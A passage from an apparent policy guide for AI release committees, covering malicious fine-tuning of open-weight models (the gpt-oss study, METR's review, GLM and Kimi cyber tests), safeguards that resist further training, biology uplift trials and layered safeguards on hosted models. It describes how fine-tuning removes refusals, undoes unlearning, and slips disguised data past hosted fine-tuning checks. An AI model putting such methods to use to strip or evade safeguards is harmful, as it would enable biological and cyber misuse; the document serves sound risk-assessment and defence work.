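The first bracket is what an attacker gains by removing refusals, which is cheap, and the second is what the more expensive domain training adds. Suppose the model scores 0 before either step, 35 with refusals removed, and 41 after domain training. Almost all of the danger then comes from removing refusals, and anyone who can find an uncensored copy has it. If the scores are 5, 10 and 41, most of the danger comes from domain training, which somebody has to pay for first. This is safer, but less so than it seems, because that person can publish the trained model and nobody else has to pay again.

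### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues first specified an attacker who has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect data in the harmful field, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The seven-figure budget in that profile limits the attacker less than it appears to. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main obstacles to this attacker building its own model are a lack of know-how and data, along with the cost of failed attempts. A committee that borrows the profile should therefore write down which skills the attacker lacks as well as how much it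 can spend.

The researchers fine-tuned the model in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the High threshold there and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

For biology, they compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get out of the hosted model with enough effort. For cybersecurity, they compared the results only with the public version of o3, which refused just 0.7% of the time.

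Anti-refusal training cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to near 0% while preserving its general ability. The table shows the tuned model's comparative results.

| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | lower | no clear difference | above the baseline of about 20% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | one point higher | about level with Kimi K2 | below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
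| Finding errors in published protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek | below the experts' median of 42% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | lower | clearly higher | below the strong-expert score of 36.4% |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | similar on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with web browsing | no comparison given |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points lower | not compared | not measured |
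| Attacks on five simulated networks | both solved none unaided | not compared | not measured |

The study and the model card disagree on two results. On tacit knowledge, the study puts the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3, while the card puts o3 ahead. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, the study reports that models solved some only with hints, while the card reports that they solved none even with hints. Neither difference would have changed the release decision, but a committee should ask for an explanation when two documents about the same tests disagree.

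Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. Neither helped much with hacking, because the original model never refused the cyber tests and the tuned model usually didn't try to browse. The tuned model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. The domain training raised its score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error.

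Wallace and colleagues also tried to get more out of the models without further training. On the multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, they had several copies answer each question and took the most common answer, which made no difference. In cybersecurity, other methods added at most four percentage points. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own machines might be able to make that many attempts. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose the attacker. Because the same score can mean different chances of success for different attackers, the file should record how many attempts each result allowed.

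OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after tuning with the company's own training methods. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and it released the weights on 5 August 2025. The timing of other companies' releases helped support the judgment about biology. When SecureBio ran its tests, the tuned gpt-oss was ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through OpenAI's work and removed most of that lead.

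### Which way the limits push the answer

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They don't all push in the same direction.

The training sets were small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. The cyber exercises, for example, included no real, previously unknown flaws. The tools were also simple, although other researchers had got better results from more complex setups in which several agents divide the work. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of the model's original training data, and nobody tried putting it back. Each of these limits makes the tuned model look weaker than a well-prepared attacker could make it, which leads the committee to underestimate absolute risk.

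The comparison with rival models, by contrast, made the new model's marginal risk look larger than it was. Wallace and colleagues didn't tune the open-weight rivals, and in most tests they gave only their own model a browser. As a partial check, they tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a hosted product that seems to combine DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Suppose a tuned model scores 41 and its best rival scores 38 without tuning, so the release seems to add three points. If the rival would score 42 with the same tuning, the release adds nothing, because attackers would do better with the rival. When an untuned rival matches a tuned model, as Kimi K2 did on one test, the committee can be fairly confident that the release adds little on that test.

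Noise doesn't consistently raise or lower the scores, but it can hide a real difference. Some of the margins of error were several points wide, especially in cybersecurity, and with a margin of four points either way, a test could easily miss a real lead of three points. People also tend to read "no clear difference" as "no difference". Reporting the largest lead that the data can't rule out would prevent that mistake.

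It is harder to tell whether the choice of tests makes the model look more or less dangerous than it is. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol. A model might do well on these and still be little help to someone working in a laboratory, or do badly and still supply the one fact that person was missing.

The study's comparison with o3 needs more scrutiny than it received. The tuned model scored below o3 on nearly every biology test, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. This is reassuring only if that judgement was right and o3 was some way below the threshold. But o3 was close to it, and by July 2025 OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Being slightly weaker than a model that nearly reached the threshold is a thin safety margin for a model that OpenAI can't recall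 once it is released.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outsiders to check the method before release. One was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It read an early draft of the study, descriptions of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It then met OpenAI's researchers and made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked highly urgent.

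METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommended changes as adopted, but METR's own table lists eight. Several of the changes clearly improved the evidence. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of a protocol test that had overestimated performance, and it separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. Without that separation, the committee can't tell the two kinds of malicious fine-tuning apart in the results.

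METR's remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. When METR asked for criteria, OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. OpenAI may well have fixed the criteria before seeing the results, but outsiders can't verify that. METR rated this recommendation as only partly addressed. It was right to press the point, because a committee that sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that almost any model would pass.

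The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether it should release the weights. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account before publication. METR states that, at OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, but that its conclusions didn't change.

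One scenario outside the scope has since become more important. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that, with no harmful intent, extensively retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to build on. The start-up may have far more money and data than the attacker in OpenAI's profile, so anyone who later misuses its work starts with a more capable model than any OpenAI tested.

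### GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the missing test

Other developers should have been using the gpt-oss study as a template a year later, but the 2026 evidence on two of the most capable open-weight models is more limited than that study's.

Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while security partners tested the model. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores for coding, research and hacking but no result after malicious fine-tuning. Z.AI may have run such a test privately, since Tse and colleagues mention safety evaluations before the weights came out. Their framework, co-written with Z.AI and published later, calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release, so by that standard the card leaves out a required result.

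The card contains strong indirect evidence of what further training can do. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.AI attributes every gain to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, with a two-hour limit per task, the number of tasks solved rose from 29 to 105 out of 869. Z.AI writes that cyber capability developed faster than the company expected.

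Further training added a great deal to GLM's hacking ability in 2026, which weakens one interpretation of the gpt-oss study, that such training adds little. The study found little improvement using OpenAI's small data set and the agent skills gpt-oss had in 2025. Z.AI is a full-scale developer, and the card doesn't give the cost of the work, so the GLM result doesn't show what an attacker with a few million dollars could do. But a well-resourced team that downloaded GLM-5.2 in June might have made similar progress without telling anyone.

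The GLM-5.3 figures are Z.AI's own, and Baptista and Chen noted in their August 2026 Reuters report on the launch that they had not been independently verified. But government testers in Britain and the United States measured ExploitBench scores of 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3, which match the scores for those models in Z.AI's table.

Those scores come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes published it on 23 July, after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model and a few days before it planned to release the weights. They asked the model to break into a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi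 K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The network was easier than most real ones. It had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its builders had deliberately included. Even so, the best open-weight model of August 2025 that OpenAI tested this way could not finish any range unaided, and within a year an open-weight model could sometimes finish a long one. The ranges differ, so this comparison doesn't measure the rate of progress.

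UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted version of Kimi K3 and describe no further training. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits, so removing refusals would probably have changed little. Their result is therefore close to $S_1$ for hacking, but they give no estimate of $S_2$. A committee deciding whether to release the weights would have needed an estimate of $S_2$, given what post-training did for GLM.

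GLM-5.2 seems to have been similarly easy to misuse. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that very basic tricks were enough to get around its refusals. CAISI (2026) found that its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released in February 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, about three weeks after the weights became public on 16 June. An outside evaluation like this helps the next committee update its table of substitutes, but it comes too late to inform the release of the model it covers.

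### Safeguards that survive further training

If fine-tuning easily removes refusals, a developer might try to build safeguards that are harder to remove. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods for making models refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous knowledge. "Unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, seems mostly to hide it. In some cases, training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back.

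*A Few Steps Further* (2026) gives a useful definition of what a defence has to achieve. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable, because a compliant model that has lost its fluency is no use. The paper measures the two conditions with a harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$, which is low when the model closely fits harmful answers, and a capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$, which is low when it does well on general tasks. An attack succeeds when both are low enough, so a committee could ask for the smallest amount of training at which this happens:

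$$n^{*} = \min\{\, n : \mathcal{L}_h(n) \le h \ \text{ and } \ \mathcal{L}_c(n) \le c \,\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training steps, and $h$ and $c$ are limits that the testers fix in advance. A defence can work by keeping the first loss high or by making the second rise whenever the first falls. If the defence still holds when the testers stop after 500 steps, they know only that $n^{*}$ is above 500. According to the paper, defences erode as training continues, so the stopping point matters as much as the result. It is most useful to express $n^{*}$ as a sum of money, which the committee can compare with the attackers' budgets.

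The choice of attacker can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes releasing a model with most of its weights open and a small, safety-critical part protected. Its threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. That exclusion is reasonable for a study of casual misuse, but it doesn't help a committee that has to plan for an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

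Filtering the training data is more promising, because fine-tuning can't restore knowledge that the model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argued for this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). In a review of that line of work, Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted adversarial fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards, and performed as well on unrelated tasks.

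The gpt-oss study is a reason not to give credit for light filtering, but it is weak evidence against thorough filtering. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved the data from several other biology sources. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did no worse on biology than o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not had its biology data halved. However, halving the data on a subject is very different from removing its most dangerous parts, and the two models differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of filtering.

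A more serious weakness of filtering is that the model can use the missing information if an attacker supplies it, or gives the model a browser to find it. Browsing was one of the main reasons the tuned gpt-oss did better at biology. Researchers also don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, according to Tse and colleagues. Filtering is probably harder for hacking than for biology, because hacking skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming. A developer that cites filtering as a safeguard should therefore test the filtered model after tuning, with a browser and relevant documents.

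### When a hosted model offers fine-tuning

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data without receiving the weights. Tse and colleagues note that this can also undo safeguards. The developer has more protection than with open weights because it can inspect the customer's data, test the tuned model before serving it, monitor its use and delete it.

A test team fine-tunes the model through the same interface as a customer, with the same limits and checks and a realistic budget. The testers try to produce a model that complies with harmful requests and to get useful help from it before the company stops them. The committee's file should show where each attempt failed. It should also include results from a copy tuned with all the checks off, so that the committee knows what harmful help the model could give if the checks failed.

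Suppose the data check stops 80% of attempts, the test before serving stops 70% of those left, and monitoring stops 60% of the remainder in time. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.024$$

or 2.4%. That looks low, but 50 independent attempts would have a 70% chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that the checks fail independently of one another. Data disguised well enough to pass the first check may produce a model that passes the second as well, so the testers should measure the whole chain and not multiply results from separate tests. How many attempts the company would tolerate before banning an account matters here as much as the strength of any single check.

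A company that hosts the model can later ban a customer who gets malicious fine-tuning past its checks, and it can repeat the test whenever it changes a check. A moderate failure rate is therefore more tolerable for a hosted service, if the company would notice the failures.

The testers should also fine-tune the model on ordinary customer data through the service. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. A test that covers only malicious customers would miss customers who weaken their models this way.

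### The minimum report

A short report on MFT is enough for a decision if it covers four things.

The evidence should begin with the attacker's budget, meaning the money, computing, staff skills, data and time that the testers assumed, and what they actually spent. For open weights, the tests need to cover at least two attackers, one who can only remove refusals and one who has the resources for serious domain training. For a frontier model, the committee should ask whether the second attacker might be a company improving the model for honest reasons.

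The file should next give the model's scores as shipped, with refusals removed, and after domain training. Each score needs its margin of error, the number of attempts allowed, the tools available, and the share of failures due to refusal. Before testing starts, the developer should record in the file what score counts as dangerous, in a form that an outside reviewer can check.

To compare the new model with substitutes, the testers should give the strongest available open-weight model the same tools and at least remove its refusals. If they can't tune it fully, they should report that they have probably overestimated the new model's lead. They should also date the comparison. Tse and colleagues also recommend testing again after any material change in training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release.

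The last item is a list of what the testers didn't try, which developers are most tempted to leave out. For gpt-oss, it would include restoring the filtered material, using more elaborate agents, and tuning the rival models. For each item, the testers should state which way the omission probably biases the result and how much it would cost to find out. If one of the cheaper items could plausibly raise the model above the danger score, the committee should have it tested before recommending that the weights be published.

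## How many people the model would newly enable

A high score after malicious fine-tuning shows what a model can do, but an attacker also has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and, for many kinds of harm, do skilled work by hand. The committee therefore needs evidence about people using the model, above all about how many would succeed with it but fail with anything else available to them.

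### Helping people who could already do it

Suppose a malicious virologist could make a dangerous virus in a year without AI, and a model cuts that to six months. The number of people capable of the attack stays the same. It rises by one if the model instead guides a student past the step where they would have given up. The student is a newly enabled user, someone who would fail at a harmful task with the best substitute for the model but succeed with the model. CSIS calls a capability significantly dangerous if it widens the group of people who can cause the harm or substantially increases the harm's speed, scale, reliability or concealment.

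Newly enabled users are mostly amateurs. There may be many of them, the police don't know who they are, and they need the model at nearly every step. Few have a professional reason to ask for hazardous details, so a developer can shut many of them out by checking credentials, with little effect on its scientific customers. Controls outside the model also help. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, which may stop an amateur who has good instructions but no materials.

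Experts are harder to exclude, because the jobs that give them dangerous skills also qualify them to pass a credential check. The developer would do better to watch for unusual patterns of work, limit how much any one customer can do, and give defenders early access.

A count of newly enabled users doesn't include what experts gain. If a ransomware gang that could attack ten companies a month uses a model to attack a hundred, it adds nothing to the count because it could already carry out attacks. Testers should therefore record how many targets one attacker could handle, in addition to time.

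### The calculation

For one type of threat actor $a$, the number of newly enabled users is

$$E_a = N_a \times \left(p_a^{\text{model}} - p_a^{\text{sub}}\right)$$

with the same terms as in the formula for added harm: the number of people who would try, and their success rates with the model and with the best substitute. Reports of uplift (the improvement in a person's performance that comes from having the model) often give a ratio, which the committee has to turn back into a difference. Doubling a success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% enables one person in 1,000, but doubling it from 20% to 40% enables 200.

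The subtraction gives a net figure, because a model can also mislead someone who would have succeeded without it. Suppose a model newly enables four people in every 100 and causes three others to fail. The success rate rises by only one point, although four people can now do harm who couldn't before. This difference between the net figure and the number of people newly enabled matters most for a model that is both helpful and unreliable. No trial can measure the number newly enabled directly, because nobody can attempt a task for the first time both with and without the model. When success is rare, the share of people newly enabled lies between the difference in success rates and $p_a^{\text{model}}$.

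### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures success rates with and without the model. Researchers recruit people who resemble a particular threat actor, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task and deadline, and count how many in each group succeed. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use the model might be more motivated or skilled than those who didn't.

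*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The tasks used harmless materials to model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

| Design choice | What Hong and colleagues did | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | trained biologists, and attackers working in teams |
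| Control group | the internet, including videos and read-only forums, but no language models | AI models that attackers can already use |
| Model group | the same internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off | custom tools and long practice with the models |
| Task | five laboratory tasks, set as goals without instructions, in an equipped laboratory | finding a laboratory and materials, and joining the tasks into one project |
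| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no study outside them | attackers who can spend longer |
| Main outcome | completing all three core tasks | partial progress |

Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, so they couldn't later pick whichever result looked best. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

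The control group matters most to a release committee. It matches the search-and-textbooks column in the table of substitutes, so the trial estimates what AI adds to the internet. To estimate what one more model adds, a committee needs a third group working with the best existing substitute. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. The extra group would still need enough people to give a useful result.

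### What happened in the laboratory

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Models seem to have helped somewhat at individual stages. Success rates were higher with models on four of the five tasks. For growing cells, the rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap on this task was 17 points and statistically significant, but that result deserves less weight because it was one of several comparisons and the people who dropped out of each group may have differed. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the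 model group for 21 of them.

The models did worst at the DNA assembly stage, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for work that depends partly on seeing how someone else does it.

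Because so few people finished, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that having a language model multiplies the success rate by about 1.4 on a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). These estimates use more of the data than the main outcome does, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. A committee that took 1.32 as its best guess and 6.6% as the starting rate would estimate an increase of about two percentage points, or roughly 210 newly enabled users for every 10,000 people who tried.

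### What a null result leaves open

It would be easy to read 5.2% against 6.6% as proof that models don't help novices, but the groups were too small to establish that. The usual formula for a 95% interval on the difference between two rates gives

$$(0.052 - 0.066) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.052 \times 0.948}{77} + \frac{0.066 \times 0.934}{76}} \approx -0.014 \pm 0.075$$

The interval runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that the model would newly enable up to about 600 of every 10,000 people who tried. A formula better suited to small counts puts the upper limit closer to 700.

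A committee can also overestimate the number of newly enabled users. Hong and colleagues give the ratio of the two success rates as 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (the same upper end as the pooled estimate). Multiplying 6.6% by 2.62 suggests more than 1,000 newly enabled users. That is too many, because a ratio that high fits the data only if the internet group's true success rate was well below 6.6%. The committee should instead calculate an interval for the difference between the two success rates.

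The trial was small for what it had to detect because the tasks proved much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power). The internet group's actual success rate was 6.6%, and at that rate the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds would raise the rate to 12.3%, which would newly enable nearly 600 people in 10,000.

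Detecting an effect that large with 80% power would take roughly 400 people in each group. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 4,700 in each. Developers are unlikely to run a trial that size for every release. They can learn more from a smaller trial by first running a pilot to find the starting rate, then choosing a task and a time limit that let more people succeed. They can also measure how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, though progress through a task isn't the same as completing it.

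The committee should decide before the trial what increase it would accept, then check whether the interval excludes anything larger. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show whether it does. The 2025 result fits that description, and it is good enough for the models in the trial if the limit is ten percentage points but leaves the question open if the limit is two.

The 600 people would be able to complete three tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had stocked, but not all of them would be capable of an attack. If one in 20 could also find the materials, set up a laboratory and join the stages together, the number would fall to 30. However, an attacker who can work for a year has more chances to recover from mistakes than a participant with eight weeks and no homework. The interval covers only chance variation in who succeeded, so the committee has to judge these other differences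 separately.

### Why novices did so much better on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result with models of about the same age. Their trial, a project of the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university partners, used eight sets of biosecurity-related questions and computing tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.4 times. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

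On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1% and experts without them scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The trial was also less strictly controlled than the one in the laboratory. Of its 57 participants, only the 47 who did the coding and long-form tasks were randomly assigned to a group. The other ten did the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. These weaknesses alone probably don't explain so large a gain, and other evidence about written work supports it. CSIS cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus.

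The two trials can both be right because knowing what to do is only part of doing it. As a simplification,

$$p_{\text{success}} = p_{\text{know}} \times p_{\text{do}}$$

where the second term is the chance that someone with the right plan can carry it out. Suppose models raise $p_{\text{know}}$ from 5% to 17%, as they raised scores on the computer, and $p_{\text{do}}$ is 20% either way. The chance of success rises from 1% to 3.4%. That would newly enable 240 people in 10,000, but a trial with 77 people in each group would usually miss it.

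Physical skill probably isn't the whole explanation, since the pooled laboratory estimate makes a gain as large as 3.4 times look unlikely for laboratory work. Over eight weeks, people with only the internet could also find good instructions, try them and learn from failure. The computer trial also suggests that a model may add little once a novice has the right document. On a long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key paper, and the people with models did no better, scoring 53.4% against 58.2% for those without. This one result isn't decisive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

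Neither trial shows the most a novice could get from the models. On a molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture. Better user habits, or an app that asks the right questions for the user, could therefore raise the success rate without any change to the model. For an open-weight release, the committee has to allow for years of such improvements.

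### Developers' own trials in 2026

Developers have rarely published uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, of seven large developers, with having run one. That trial had groups of eight to ten people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

Anthropic has since tested how much newer models help people, mostly with written work. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a study that asked biologists with doctoral training to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than six people with only the internet. Ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged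 6.6.

None of the twelve participants wrote a protocol free of critical errors, so on a strict definition of success the model newly enabled no one. But no successes in twelve attempts is consistent with a true success rate as high as 22%. The averages are noisy too. People using Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial made fewer errors on average than people using its successor, perhaps because they had four days instead of three. And because every participant had a doctorate in biology, the trial is better evidence of how much the model helps people who are already close to succeeding than of whether it enables novices.

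The June card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which five less specialised teams of three wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. The teams reported moderate to high help from the model at most stages, but Anthropic found critical gaps in every plan. In another exercise, biologists designed a defence against a crop disease, each working with someone skilled in using language models. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. The model seems to have both made up for missing expertise and saved a great deal of time.

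Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September. The specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Every team had the model in both exercises, so neither exercise measured how people would have done without it. Seven of the nine participants in September thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model, but opinions like these are a poor replacement for a control group. In the laboratory trial, people without models became more convinced over time that a model would have helped, while those who had one became less convinced that it was helping.

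Tests of the model alone don't fill the gap either. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on its knowledge tests. But OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions when the laboratory trial began, and the people using models of that generation still mostly failed. A high score is a good reason to run a trial, but it doesn't reliably predict the result. The laboratory result is also weak evidence about models released a year later.

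A full trial rarely fits between the end of training and a planned launch. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, relying on quicker tests in between, and tightening safeguards if a later trial finds a danger. The proposal applies only to releases a developer can reverse. Before releasing open weights, the committee needs a relevant trial or has to use the highest estimate that existing evidence allows.

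### How many people would try

Trials can estimate the difference in success rates, but not how many people want to cause harm. Evidence on the number of such people comes from past attacks, reports of abuse and expert judgement, which are all weak sources.

Records of past attacks cover only people who tried with the tools available at the time. A capable model might also draw in people who would otherwise have given up early or never started because the work looked too hard. Severe attacks are also too rare to give a stable rate. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking. The company uses the estimates to decide which scenarios to prioritize, and they are too uncertain to support much more than that.

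Abuse reports are more current, but they count suspicious requests, including those from students, novelists and safety testers. One attacker may also have several accounts, and attackers who use a private copy of an open-weight model don't appear at all. A developer can improve the estimate by investigating a random sample of the accounts it flags. Suppose it flags 2,000 accounts, investigates 200 and finds one serious attempt. Its best estimate is ten serious attempts among the 2,000, but a 95% interval extends to about 55.

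Forecasts of the overall danger put some limit on the number of attempts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people: biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. After seeing the laboratory results, the median respondent put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.2%. If each attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of causing such an outbreak, that would imply about two attempts a year. At one in 100,000, it would imply about 200. The number of deliberate attempts would be lower, because the forecast includes accidents. 10,000 attempts a year would fit the forecast only if each had about a one in five million chance, so the 10,000 in the earlier calculation is a convenient unit, not an estimate.

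We have good reasons to distrust these numbers. Before seeing the results, the middle half of the respondents gave outbreak risks from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. They also misjudged how well students would do in the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core sequence with the internet and 27% with models, which would have meant 1,500 newly enabled users per 10,000. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. The respondents may be no better at judging how many people would attempt an attack.

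The respondents also didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. Given that result, their median estimate of outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, even though the success rate was five times as high with models. This is reasonable, because an attacker also needs materials, secrecy and a way to spread the pathogen.

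The committee should report newly enabled users per 1,000 people who try, then work out how many people would have to try each year to change its recommendation. Suppose it would accept at most one newly enabled user a year. If the model raises the success rate by two percentage points, it reaches that limit when 50 people try each year. If it raises the rate by six points, it reaches the limit at about 17. The committee can then ask counter-terrorism specialists whether the real number is likely to be above 50 or below 17, which is easier than estimating the number itself. If they think it lies in between, a larger trial could change the decision and is worth paying for.

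## What safeguards cost attackers and legitimate users

Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial with the models' safety classifiers off. Someone misusing a hosted model would normally have to get past those classifiers and several other protections, which takes time, money and skill, and they would risk getting caught. The same protections delay or refuse legitimate users. Safeguard friction includes the burden on both groups. The committee needs to compare the two, because a developer can always make misuse harder by refusing more of everyone's requests.

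### The layers on a hosted model

Developers protect a hosted model with several layers, in the hope that an attack that gets past one will fail at another.

| Layer | What it should stop | Attackers it mainly affects | What legitimate users notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | requests for harmful help, whether open or disguised | novices | the model declines a harmless question |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | harmful exchanges that the model didn't refuse | people who can get past refusals | an answer stops partway |
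| Account-level checks | repeated attempts, and sensitive work by strangers | persistent attackers, and those who can't pass as professionals | vetting, stricter refusals or a suspended account |
| Monitoring and response | misuse that got through, and weaknesses that are starting to spread | organised groups, and anyone who copies their methods | an occasional investigation |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. The model is trained to refuse some requests. A fast classifier then picks out conversations about sensitive biology or hacking, and a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the answer if it looks dangerous. OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers, so that both are less likely to miss the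 same request. If an account keeps setting off these checks, the company can monitor it more closely, apply stricter refusals or ban it. Anthropic uses similar layers on its more dangerous models and also pays outsiders to report weaknesses through a bug bounty.

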